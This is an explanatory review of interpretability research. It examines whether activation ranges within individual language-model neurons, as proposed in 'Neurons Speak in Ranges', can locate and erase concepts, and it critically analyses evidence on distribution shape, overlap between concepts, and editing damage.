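# Activation ranges within neurons as units for locating and editing concepts

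## Neurons, concepts and the case for a smaller unit

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by studying the numbers inside it. In a language model, these numbers come in long lists, and each position in a list is called a neuron. One long-standing approach studies neurons one at a time. Researchers look for a concept that makes a neuron's number large, then change that number and check whether the model's handling of the concept changes too. This approach would work best if each neuron stood for one concept, but very often neurons don't.

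In February 2025, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues at the University of Kentucky and Dalhousie University proposed a unit smaller than the neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* assigns a concept to an interval of a neuron's values and leaves values outside that interval free for other concepts. To suppress the concept, they set the neuron to zero only when its value falls inside the interval.

### Neurons, activations and concepts

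A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers for each token, the hidden vector. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden vector that came in. With the normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

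$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$. The running total that every layer adds to has the name residual stream.

Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of $h_\ell$. GPT-2, the small 2019 OpenAI model they use in many of their experiments, has 768 neurons per layer. A neuron's activation is its value for a given token in a given input.

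Other papers use "neuron" differently. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a neuron is a unit in the middle of the feed-forward block, and the experiments in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also concern such units. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of these units separately, so it matters whether a concept is on one unit or spread over ten. The network applies no such function to the coordinates of a layer's output, so by the argument in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, there is no reason to expect concepts to line up with those coordinates, apart from quirks of training.

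*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with two neurons that each represent one concept, with activations $f_1$ and $f_2$. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees changes the activations to $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. No information is lost, since rotating back restores the original, but both neurons now respond to both concepts. The first neuron's activation is positive for one concept and negative for the other, so an interval of values can pick out a concept. The second neuron's activation is the same for both concepts, so no interval can distinguish them.

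Trained networks show some preference for particular axes. Training leaves certain coordinates of the residual stream with unusual statistics, according to earlier work that *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) builds on. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) concerns response patterns that recur along single coordinates in independently trained models. So a coordinate of a layer's output can be meaningful, although the architecture does not guarantee it.

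"Concept" also needs defining. Barez and colleagues define it broadly, as a reusable piece of information that can be recognised across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Haider and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean a category label on an input or on part of one, such as a word. In AG News, a collection of news articles, the four concepts are world, sports, business and science/technology. An activation range computed for "sports" from this data therefore reflects what the people who labelled the articles meant by the word.

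### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Researchers first found neurons with mixed responses in image classifiers. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Nguyen and colleagues described "multifaceted" neurons in 2016, and a year later Olah and colleagues helped to popularise the idea with a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts another case, neuron 1929 of the classifier ResNet50, which is highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars.

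Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The definition Barez and colleagues use requires a neuron to take large values for two distinct concepts. It also includes a causal condition that interventions on those values must influence the model's behaviour on both concepts.

The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more features of its input than it has neurons. Since most features are absent from most inputs, they can share neurons with little interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave this account its standard form, using small networks trained on artificial data, for example with five features in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, which is called superposition.

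Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features in one neuron. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the neuron holds $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when each feature appears in one input out of a hundred. A linear decoder, which cannot treat positive and negative values separately, never recovers more than half. With only two features, the neuron has a separate range for each. In a real hidden vector, each neuron's value is a sum of contributions from many features, so the ranges overlap.

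The other common explanation is that features come to share neurons by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen even when a network has more than enough neurons for every feature. The random starting weights sometimes tie two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the tie. Regularisation (a pressure in training towards simpler solutions) and noise in the neurons can both cause this. The two explanations are compatible, and a network may have some neurons that are shared for each reason.

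Some neurons may appear polysemantic because they respond to a word that has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) draws attention to inputs that count as different concepts but contain the same word, such as "bank" for a lender and for the side of a river.

Haider and colleagues looked for sharing among the neurons that should be most specialised. For each category in a dataset, they ranked GPT-2's neurons by average absolute activation and kept the top 30%. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the two categories' lists overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%. This is decent evidence of sharing, but it meets only half of Barez and colleagues' definition, because a neuron with large absolute activations on all text will be on every list, whatever it contributes to the answer.

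Much of the field has responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for other units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept even where no neuron does. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) recommends principal components, the directions across many neurons along which activations vary most, at least for networks like the image classifier AlexNet. Haider and colleagues instead kept the neuron and divided its activations into ranges.

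### Erasure as a test

A claim that certain neurons carry a concept needs a test, and a common one is concept erasure: disable the neurons and see which answers change. Suppose a model $M$ assigns every input $x$ to one concept. For a target concept $c$, Haider and colleagues ask an ideal edited model $M'$ to satisfy

$$M'(x) \neq M(x) \ \text{ if } M(x) = c, \qquad M'(x) = M(x) \ \text{ if } M(x) \neq c.$$

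Meeting both conditions at once is difficult, since scrambling every answer would meet the left one and changing nothing would meet the right. Both conditions compare the edited model's answers with its own earlier answers, which may have been wrong, and any change of answer on the target inputs counts. Real edits don't fully meet both conditions, so experiments record how far accuracy drops on the target concept and on the other concepts in the dataset, called auxiliary concepts.

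The popular way to attempt this is whole-neuron masking, which sets the chosen neurons to zero for every input. Suppose a neuron's value averages 4 on sports articles and −2 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case, and the later layers use a value near 4 as evidence of sports and a value near −2 as evidence of business. Setting the neuron to zero removes the evidence of sports from the sports articles, but it also removes the evidence of business from the business articles, which the edit was not meant to affect.

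If we instead zero the neuron only when its value lies between 2.75 and 5.25, the sports average plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, nearly all sports articles lose their evidence, while a business article at −2 is unaffected. This works only because the two averages are far apart. If business articles averaged 3 instead of −2, about 69% of them would fall in the sports interval and lose their evidence too.

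The mask also depends on nothing except the value. A recipe or a line of computer code that happens to put the neuron at 3.5 gets the same zero as a match report. Accuracy on the dataset's own categories cannot detect this kind of harm, so Haider and colleagues also use two measures of general ability:

- Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ tokens that actually occur, its perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i\right)$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model did as badly as if it had chosen evenly among 20 tokens at every step, so lower is better.
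- MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, and guessing scores about 25%.

### The proposal and its three claims

Before Haider and colleagues, Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the top of a neuron's activation range accounts for a very small part of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from those behind the highest. They concluded that a neuron is best understood as a linear combination of concepts. Haider and colleagues went on to mark off each concept by its own interval of activations and edit the model through those intervals, a method they named NeuronLens.

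In the first version of their paper, Haider and colleagues called activation ranges the "true fundamental unit of interpretability". The abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 is more careful. In it, they describe the distributions as "often" Gaussian-like, a qualifier missing from the 2025 abstract, and present the advantage of ranges as a hypothesis.

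The question of fundamental units rests on three narrower claims, one about the shape of the distributions, one about their separation, and one about the damage from editing. Each can be true or false independently of the others.

There is fairly good evidence that a neuron's activations for a given concept form a roughly Gaussian, bell-shaped distribution. For GPT-2 on five datasets, Haider and colleagues report an average skewness within 0.01 of zero, which means near-perfect symmetry. They report an average kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, between 3.0 and 3.9, compared with 3 for a true Gaussian. But this shape doesn't help with editing if the distributions for two concepts occupy the same range.

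The method depends on different concepts occupying different ranges of the same neuron. Haider and colleagues describe "minimal overlap" in the journal abstract, but the results in their appendix are much more mixed. For BERT (a 2018 Google model) on DBPedia-14 (a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories), overlap was below 25% in 86% of the pairwise comparisons between concepts. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on a dataset of emotions, overlap was below 25% in only 4% of comparisons and above 75% in 42%. Haider and colleagues list the remaining overlap as a limitation.

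The practical claim is that editing a range harms other concepts less than editing the whole neuron. Most published comparisons support this, though the harm can still be large. In the first version's AG News test with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the auxiliary concepts fell by 48 percentage points under range masking and 66 under whole-neuron masking. The loss can be smaller even when the concepts' ranges overlap heavily, because range masking zeroes only some of the values that whole-neuron masking zeroes. If 80% of another concept's values fall inside the target's interval on each neuron, the other 20% are left unchanged, and across hundreds of edited neurons that may be enough to keep many answers right.

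## What one neuron responds to at different activation levels

A range of values can stand for a concept only if the inputs that put a neuron in that range have something in common. Many published descriptions of neurons cover only the highest activations, so they don't show whether this is true of lower ranges. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image classifiers, keeps the highest 0.5% of a neuron's activations and looks for a concept that matches them. MILAN, a later method, describes a neuron from the 15 images that activate it most. Four research groups have since looked at a wider span of activations, two in image classifiers and two in language models.

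### How much the lower activations matter

Lower activations could be noise with no effect on the output. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on ResNet-50 with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In this kind of network a neuron is a channel, which produces a grid of values covering the whole image. They averaged the grid to get one activation per image. Then they set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (its penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) changed on each image. They define the impact of neuron $k$ on image $x$ as

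$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}.$$

Both changes compare the intact network with the edited one, as fractions of the network's total accuracy and total loss on the dataset. A positive impact means that the neuron helps on that image. With the images sorted from highest activation to lowest, the share of a neuron's impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ is

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|},$$

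where $D$ is the set of images. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's impact, the top 100 for 1.5%, the top tenth for 31% and the top half for 77%, which leaves 23% for the lower half. The top 15 had nearly nine times the average impact per image, but they are too few to account for much of the total. The top tenth's share grew with depth, from 12% in the first layer to 39% in the last block of layers.

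Because the sums use absolute values, images on which the neuron does harm count as much as images on which it helps, and tiny effects on thousands of images add up. The result is good evidence that lower activations affect the output, but it doesn't show whether they correspond to any concept.

### Sorting a neuron's activations into clusters

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for concepts at every level. They extended a method from Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, who had replaced Network Dissection's single concept with a logical formula such as "cat OR dog". The main experiments use the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller classifier trained on pictures of places, and Ade20K, a set of images in which annotators have marked the area that each concept covers.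 For each neuron, the method has three steps:

1. Collect the neuron's non-zero activations at every location in every image.
2. Split them into five clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby numbers. The smallest and largest values in a cluster become the ends of its range.
3. For each range, search for the formula of up to three concepts, linked by OR, AND or AND NOT, whose marked areas best match the places where the activation is in the range.

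Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the formula matches the activations. It is the area they share divided by the area that either covers. Running this search five times per neuron would have been too slow, so La Rosa and colleagues devised a shortcut that estimates a formula's score before computing it. In a test on 100 neurons, the shortcut reduced the number of formulas to score exactly from about 39,700 to 129 per neuron, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

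The results for ResNet18 vary a lot between clusters:

| Cluster | Neurons with a default label | Average IoU | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest values) | 93% | 0.27 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 12.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest values) | 0% | 0.09 | 13.8% |

A default label is a formula like "black OR blue OR grey", which fits part of almost any photograph. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every cluster got a default label, so the search returns these labels when activations have nothing to do with image content. They call ranges with these labels unspecialized. These ranges also have the highest IoU, presumably because common colours cover so much of every image, so a high score is weak evidence that a range means something.

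In ResNet18, the unspecialized ranges are at the bottom of the scale because the layer turns negative values into zero. In DenseNet161, a classifier tested at a layer that keeps negative values, they are in the middle. In that model, 95% of neurons had a default label in cluster 3, compared with 5% in each of the two end clusters. The lack of a concept is therefore associated with activations near zero, and strongly negative values can be as specialized as strongly positive ones.

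Away from zero, a neuron's label often changes with its activation level. Neuron 368 is labelled with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Neuron 455 responds to streets throughout, but in more specific settings as the activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts at different activation levels. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the highest activations. Some of that increase would occur regardless of how the neurons behave, because five formulas are more likely than one to include an unrelated concept. La Rosa and colleagues warn that the judgement is subjective.

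Neuron 455 is an example of what they call progressive specialization, in which lower activations correspond to general concepts such as "building" or "sky" and higher ones to more complex objects. They noticed that the higher activations often fall on an object and the lower ones on its surroundings. This suggests a simple explanation for some of the changes in label. A neuron that detects one object may respond most strongly at its centre and more weakly around it, and the formula for the lower range then refers to whatever is usually next to the object.

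There are also reasons to doubt that the five clusters are natural units. K-means returns five clusters whenever it is set to find five, even if the values form one smooth hump. When La Rosa and colleagues increased the number of clusters, up to 15, several labels were repeated and fewer than about 30% were new. In the top cluster, the concepts in the formula cover only 22% of the activations on average, so most of a neuron's highest activations come from something the label doesn't mention.

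To test whether the network uses each range, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one cluster at a time and counted how many predictions changed (last column of the table). Masking any of the five clusters, even the mostly unspecialized cluster 1, changed some predictions. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, almost as many as masking all of cluster 5. This agrees with Oikarinen and Weng's result that the highest activations matter most individually but don't account for everything. However, the test counts any change of prediction, so it can't show whether masking neuron 368's windmill range affects windmills more than closets. We would need to know that to call the range a windmill unit.

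### Separate ranges or a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng also found neurons that respond to different inputs at different activation levels. They divided the activations of ResNet-50 neurons into eight equal intervals and plotted which image classes fell in each. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds, but the type of bird varies with the activation level.

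Even so, they prefer a weighted sum of concepts to separate ranges, and predict a neuron's activation as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, taken from human labels or from a separate model that matches images to words. A regression picks the concepts and their weights to fit the whole scale at once, and usually needs four or five concepts for a ResNet-50 neuron. For neuron 136 the weights include 2.78 for snowmobile, 2.60 for ski and 1.97 for sled. On this account, dogs appear lower on the scale because they have a smaller weight, and there is no boundary at which the neuron stops representing dogs and starts representing snow.

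Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2.6 for skis and 0.8 for dogs. A clear picture of a dog produces an activation of 0.8, and so does a picture with a 31% probability of containing skis, perhaps because the skis are far away and half buried. An edit that zeroes activations near 0.8 would affect both pictures. A picture of a dog next to a pair of skis produces 3.4, which neither concept reaches alone, so an edit to either concept's range could miss it.

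But a weighted sum can also produce well-separated ranges. If nearly every image clearly contains only one of the two concepts, the values will cluster around 0.8 and 2.6, and an interval around either will work well. The two descriptions make different predictions only for mixed or uncertain inputs. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such inputs are, and a dataset that gives each input exactly one label doesn't show which inputs are mixed or uncertain.

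Oikarinen and Weng object to La Rosa and colleagues' ranges mainly because they are complicated. Five ranges with three concepts each give 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in ways that are hard to follow, and Oikarinen and Weng believe a weighted sum can be about as complete with far fewer. They also object to logical formulas because these reduce an activation to "in the range" or "not in the range" and discard its exact value. Both objections are reasonable, but Oikarinen and Weng didn't test them against the clustered method. They compared the weighted sum with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, which all focus on the highest activations.

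In the last block of ResNet-50, the weighted sum's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best of those three. A harder test replaces the real activation with the predicted one and measures how much the network's loss changes. The weighted sum scored 0.07 on this test, where perfect predictions would score 1 and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the shortfall is because neurons don't have simple explanations. If they're right, a list of ranges may not do much better.

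They also tried the method on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. In its final layer, the average correlation was 0.35 for units inside the feed-forward block but only 0.15 for coordinates of the residual stream. In the layer before, the averages were 0.31 and 0.26, respectively. The neurons Haider and colleagues study are residual stream coordinates, so evidence from ResNet channels may make them look easier to interpret than they are.

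### Levels within language-model neurons

There is less evidence about what neurons in language models respond to at each activation level. In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) asked whether tokens in the same segment of a neuron's activations also belong to the same part of the category that the neuron responds to. They use "intra-neuronal attention" to mean the selection of tokens by activation level, which is separate from the attention part of a transformer layer. They found a correspondence between activation segments and categories, but they call it "tenuous", and it held only for tokens with very high activations. If that is typical, lower activation ranges will often contain tokens with little in common.

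Pichat and colleagues also describe an effect from their earlier work that they call activation dispersion. A neuron in one layer responds to a category of tokens, and a neuron in the next layer responds to a subset of them. They found that the tokens in this subset do not occupy one continuous range of the first neuron's activations.

This is less strange than it sounds, because a neuron in the next layer adds up inputs from many neurons. Suppose that it adds the values of neurons A and B and responds when the total is at least 6. A token with values 5 and 1 qualifies, and so does a token with values 1 and 5, but a token with values 3 and 1 doesn't. On neuron A, the tokens that qualify are at 5 and 1, and the one that doesn't is between them at 3. No single interval on A picks out the right tokens, although A contributes to the selection. (Whether concepts are better described by such combinations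 of neurons is a larger dispute.)

Haider and colleagues argue that if concepts were split into disconnected ranges of activation, their statistics would have shown departures from a bell shape. Both findings can be true, since Haider and colleagues studied categories chosen by people, while Pichat and colleagues studied groups of tokens selected by other neurons.

In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) cite the ranges of Haider and colleagues with approval, but they describe neurons differently. They describe a neuron as combining several categories from neurons in the previous layer, with a "critical categorical zone" where those categories intersect and the tokens are most alike. On their account, the most useful part of the activation scale is where categories overlap, whereas range editing works best where they are separate.

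Haider and colleagues examined the texts that produced different activation levels in Llama-3.2-3B. They computed the activation range of each AG News class on a neuron and took ten texts each from the lower edge, the mean and the upper edge. They then gave the texts to Gemini Pro, a Google language model, which assigned each group a theme from the dataset's classes and highlighted the words that supported it. They published three shortened examples for each of these levels for two neurons.

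Neuron 1525 is mainly associated with science and technology. The texts at its mean activation are about microprocessors and server chips. At the upper edge of its activation range, the texts lean towards business, with subscription plans for Wi-Fi hotspots and a phone company on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. At the lower edge, the theme is "World / Sports", and the examples include a genetic experiment that produced marathon runners and a story about soldiers voting by e-mail.

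Neuron 2587 is mainly associated with business. Texts at its mean activation are about the bank UBS and a drinks company's earnings. (The body of the paper gives "Sci/Tech" here, but the table and its examples indicate business.) The upper edge leans towards technology, with stories about the software company Oracle's sales and the chip designer Arm's $910 million purchase of another firm. The lower edge is again "World / Sports", with stories about the London Stock Exchange planning an office in Hong Kong and Halliburton's shares rising after a US Army decision.

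Haider and colleagues take this as qualitative evidence that different concepts occupy characteristic regions of a neuron's scale. The main problem is that the judge, Gemini Pro, wasn't blind. It received the class labels and each group's position on the range, so it could identify which texts came from an edge before it looked for a theme. News stories about technology companies nearly always contain some business words, and a judge looking for them will find them. The published examples show how much room there was for interpretation. A story about an IBM supercomputer overtaking a Japanese one is under "World / Sports", while a story about the share price of Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, is an example of pure business. A better test would have given the judge the same texts in random order, without their positions, and checked whether it could sort them.

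Even if the themes are accurate, the drift from sport to business takes place within one concept's range. Haider and colleagues drew the texts for each neuron from the distribution of a single class, so the marathon runners and the Wi-Fi plans both fall in the range their method assigns to science and technology. The drift looks more like a gradual change in how much an article resembles the other classes, as a weighted sum would predict, than a set of separate compartments. Articles at the edges of the range are also unusual, since about 99% of a class's articles would lie between those edges if the distribution were Gaussian.

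Together, these studies are strong evidence that a neuron's meaning can't be read from its highest activations alone. But the inputs could also change with the activation level because the neuron adds up several concepts with different weights, or because it responds more weakly around the edges of a single object. Neither would make each level a separate concept.

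## Testing whether concepts separate within a neuron

A range edit spares other concepts only if most of their activations lie outside the target concept's range. Anyone planning an edit can check this before changing the model. They can test whether each concept's activations form a single hump, since an interval around the mean is a good summary only if they do. They can also measure how far apart the humps for different concepts are.

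### Collecting and plotting the activations

Haider and colleagues run a model on labelled texts, store each text's hidden vector at one layer, and sort the vectors by concept. This gives one list of activations per concept for every neuron. In BERT, the vector comes from a marker at the start of the input, which BERT classifiers use to choose a label. In GPT-2 and Llama, it comes from the last token, just before the model writes the label.

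A model that is about to output "sports" for one article and "business" for another must have different hidden vectors near its output. A neuron that separates the two classes at that point may therefore reflect the coming label more than the article's subject, and it may not separate the same subjects in the middle of ordinary text.

The models were also prepared differently. The versions of BERT and GPT-2 had extra training on each dataset, while Llama-3.2-3B had only a few worked examples in its prompt. For Llama, Haider and colleagues kept 2,000 texts per class, all of which the model had labelled correctly. Leaving out the texts it got wrong probably makes the classes look more separate, because such texts are often borderline.

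The next step is to plot a smoothed histogram for each concept on the same axis. Haider and colleagues ranked GPT-2 neurons by their average absolute activation for one AG News class and plotted six of them. The curves for the four classes overlap least on the two highest-ranked neurons (481 and 447), more on two from the middle of the ranking, and most on the two at the bottom.

But a high rank doesn't guarantee separation. Neurons 480 and 675 are both in the top 5% for all four classes. The curves on neuron 480 are partly separate, whereas those on neuron 675 overlap completely, so no interval on neuron 675 can pick out sports. Another plot shows four randomly chosen DBPedia-14 classes on 11 neurons that are in the top 5% for every class in that dataset. Most of these neurons separate some of the four classes from others. The plots are good evidence that some neurons separate classes, but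 they can't show how common such neurons are.

### The shape of one concept's distribution

Three statistics describe how close a distribution is to a Gaussian. All of them start by standardising the activations, so that $z_i = (x_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation:

- Skewness is the average of $z_i^3$. It is positive if the long tail is on the right and negative if it is on the left.
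- Kurtosis is the average of $z_i^4$, which is 3 for a Gaussian.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is $\max_x |F(x) - \Phi(x)|$, where $F(x)$ is the share of standardised activations at or below $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the share a Gaussian would have there.

Haider and colleagues count a neuron as "practically normal" if its KS distance from a Gaussian is at most 0.1. A conventional significance test would be too strict because AG News has 30,000 training articles per class. With that many values, the test would reject a Gaussian even at a distance below 0.01, which is too small to make a practical difference to an edit.

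Their results for GPT-2 are:

| Dataset | Average skewness | Average kurtosis | Share within the KS tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.0014 | 3.66 | 100% |
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | −0.0083 | 3.20 | 100% |
| AG News | −0.0013 | 3.21 | 99.2% |
| Emotions | 0.0015 | 3.02 | 94.5% |
| DBPedia-14 | −0.0007 | 3.94 | 97.8% |

They describe the results for Llama as similar.

The skewness column is the weakest evidence in the table because positive and negative values cancel in the average. If half the neurons had a skewness of 1 and the other half −1, the average would be 0 although every neuron was skewed. Nothing obvious in training would make one sign more common than the other, so we'd expect an average near 0 whether or not individual neurons were skewed.

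Averaging kurtosis across neurons also hides differences between them. An average of 3.9 could mean that every neuron has slightly heavy tails, or that 99 out of 100 neurons are Gaussian and the other has a kurtosis of 93. Slightly heavy tails have little effect on a range. In a typical heavy-tailed distribution with a kurtosis of 3.9 (a Student's t), just under 2% of values lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.2% for a Gaussian.

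The KS result is more convincing because each neuron has to pass separately. However, the tolerance of 0.1 is generous. Suppose that half of a concept's activations come from a Gaussian centred at −1.5 and half from one centred at 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined distribution has two visible humps and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.80$. Its largest gap from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation is near $x = 1.05$:

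$$F(1.05) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(-0.45) + \Phi(2.55)\right] \approx 0.660, \qquad \Phi(1.05/1.80) \approx 0.720.$$

The KS distance is therefore about 0.06, well within the tolerance. If the two centres are four standard deviations apart, the curve between the humps falls to about a quarter of its peak height, but the distance is 0.099 and the neuron still passes.

This weakens Haider and colleagues' argument that their statistics would have revealed a concept split across separate activation ranges. A single neuron's kurtosis would reveal the split, at about 2.0 in the first example and 1.7 in the second. But in an average over hundreds of neurons, a few heavy-tailed neurons could hide the split.

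Still, most of the distributions probably do have a single hump. A neuron in the residual stream adds up contributions from every earlier layer, and sums of many small contributions tend to be bell-shaped. But almost any large group of similar texts would give a bell shape for the same reason, so the shape isn't much evidence that the group's label is a concept the network uses.

### How much pairs of concepts overlap

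For separation, Haider and colleagues compared every pair of concepts within each dataset. The table shows the share of comparisons at each level of overlap:

| Model | Dataset | Below 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 85.9% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.1% | 17.9% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| BERT | AG News | 52.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
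| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 66.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 22.9% | 27.0% | 25.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBPedia-14 | 26.8% | 25.4% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4.4% | 19.7% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG News | 17.9% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 28.1% |

Haider and colleagues use the phrase "minimal overlap" in their journal abstract, which fits the results for BERT on DBPedia-14 and perhaps GPT-2 on the same dataset. In five of the nine rows, including all three Llama rows, most comparisons overlap by more than a quarter.

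The ordering of the models in the table suggests that some of the separation comes from training on the labels, which BERT and GPT-2 had and Llama didn't. But the models also differ in size and design, which could explain the ordering too. The same figures for one model before and after training on a dataset would help distinguish these explanations.

Haider and colleagues also give a row for Llama with all the data combined, in which 43.4% of comparisons are below 25%. No average of the three separate Llama rows could be that high, so the combined row presumably includes pairs from different datasets, such as "sports news" and "joy". Texts from different datasets also differ in style, in the examples in the prompt and in the list of possible labels, so separation between them isn't good evidence that a range can distinguish sports from business.

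The percentages come from the AUROC, a standard measure of how well a number sorts items into two groups. Here it is the probability $A$ that a random activation from one concept is higher than a random activation from the other. It is 0.5 if the two distributions are identical and 0 or 1 if they don't overlap at all. Haider and colleagues don't say how they convert this to a percentage, but a natural choice is

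$$\text{overlap} = 2\min(A,\, 1 - A).$$

With this formula, an overlap of 25% means that $A$ is 0.875 or 0.125. For two Gaussians of equal width, the means are then 1.63 standard deviations apart, and an interval of 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the target's mean would contain 81% of the other concept's activations. If the percentages instead refer to the area shared by the two curves, the means are 2.3 standard deviations apart and the interval contains 58%. So even in the best column, some comparisons involve neurons where a range edit would affect most of the other concept's activations.

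This happens because the range is wide. Each range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of its mean, so two ranges of equal width overlap unless their means are at least five standard deviations apart. For fourteen concepts to have separate ranges of equal width on one neuron, their means would have to span at least 65 standard deviations. It's much more plausible that a neuron separates a few concepts from the rest, as in the DBPedia-14 plot.

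The neurons chosen for an edit may still separate concepts somewhat better than the table suggests. AUROC measures only which concept tends to have higher values, so it can overstate the overlap when one concept's values cluster tightly and the other's spread out on both sides of them. Haider and colleagues also don't describe the table as limited to high-ranked neurons, which separate concepts better in their plots.

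In earlier work, Pichat and colleagues also found that the groups of tokens a neuron responds to overlap in activation, spreading across the neuron's segments rather than each having its own. The groups' average activations differed most when at least one group had a high average, and differed little among groups with low averages.

### Where separation begins in GPT-2

Haider and colleagues repeated the shape tests and plots for all 12 layers of GPT-2 on AG News. In the first layer, 79% of neurons are within the KS tolerance. The share rises to 95% in the second layer and is between 97% and 99% from the third onwards. Average kurtosis falls from 3.93 in the first layer to 3.21 in the last, with a small rise in between.

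In the early layers, however, the curves for the four classes lie on top of each other. They begin to separate around layers 5 and 6 and move further apart in deeper layers. By layer 3, nearly every neuron passes the shape test, but the plots show no separation between the classes.

Haider and colleagues' explanation is that early layers in language models usually handle basic features of the text and later ones handle meaning. This is plausible, but the measurements come from the last token before GPT-2's answer, so the curves could also move apart because the model is selecting a label. Haider and colleagues judged the separation by eye from six neurons per layer, so "layers 5 and 6" is only approximate. The finding is one reason to make range edits late in the network, where they also tend to do less damage to other classes.

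### A single score for separation

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, define a score that covers all the concepts in a dataset at once. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is. If a neuron's activation falls in bin $b$ with probability $p_b$, its entropy in bits is $H = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$. The score for a layer takes five steps:

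1. For each of the $k$ concepts, estimate the distribution $f_i$ of the neuron's activations.
2. Average these into a mixture, $M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$, which gives every concept equal weight.
3. Subtract the average entropy of the separate distributions from the entropy of the mixture. The result is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, $\mathrm{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)$.
4. Take the square root and divide by its largest possible value, so that the neuron's score is $D = \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}}/\sqrt{\log_2 k}$.
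5. Average $D$ over all neurons in the layer.

If the distributions are identical, mixing them changes nothing and the score is 0. If they don't overlap at all, the score is 1.

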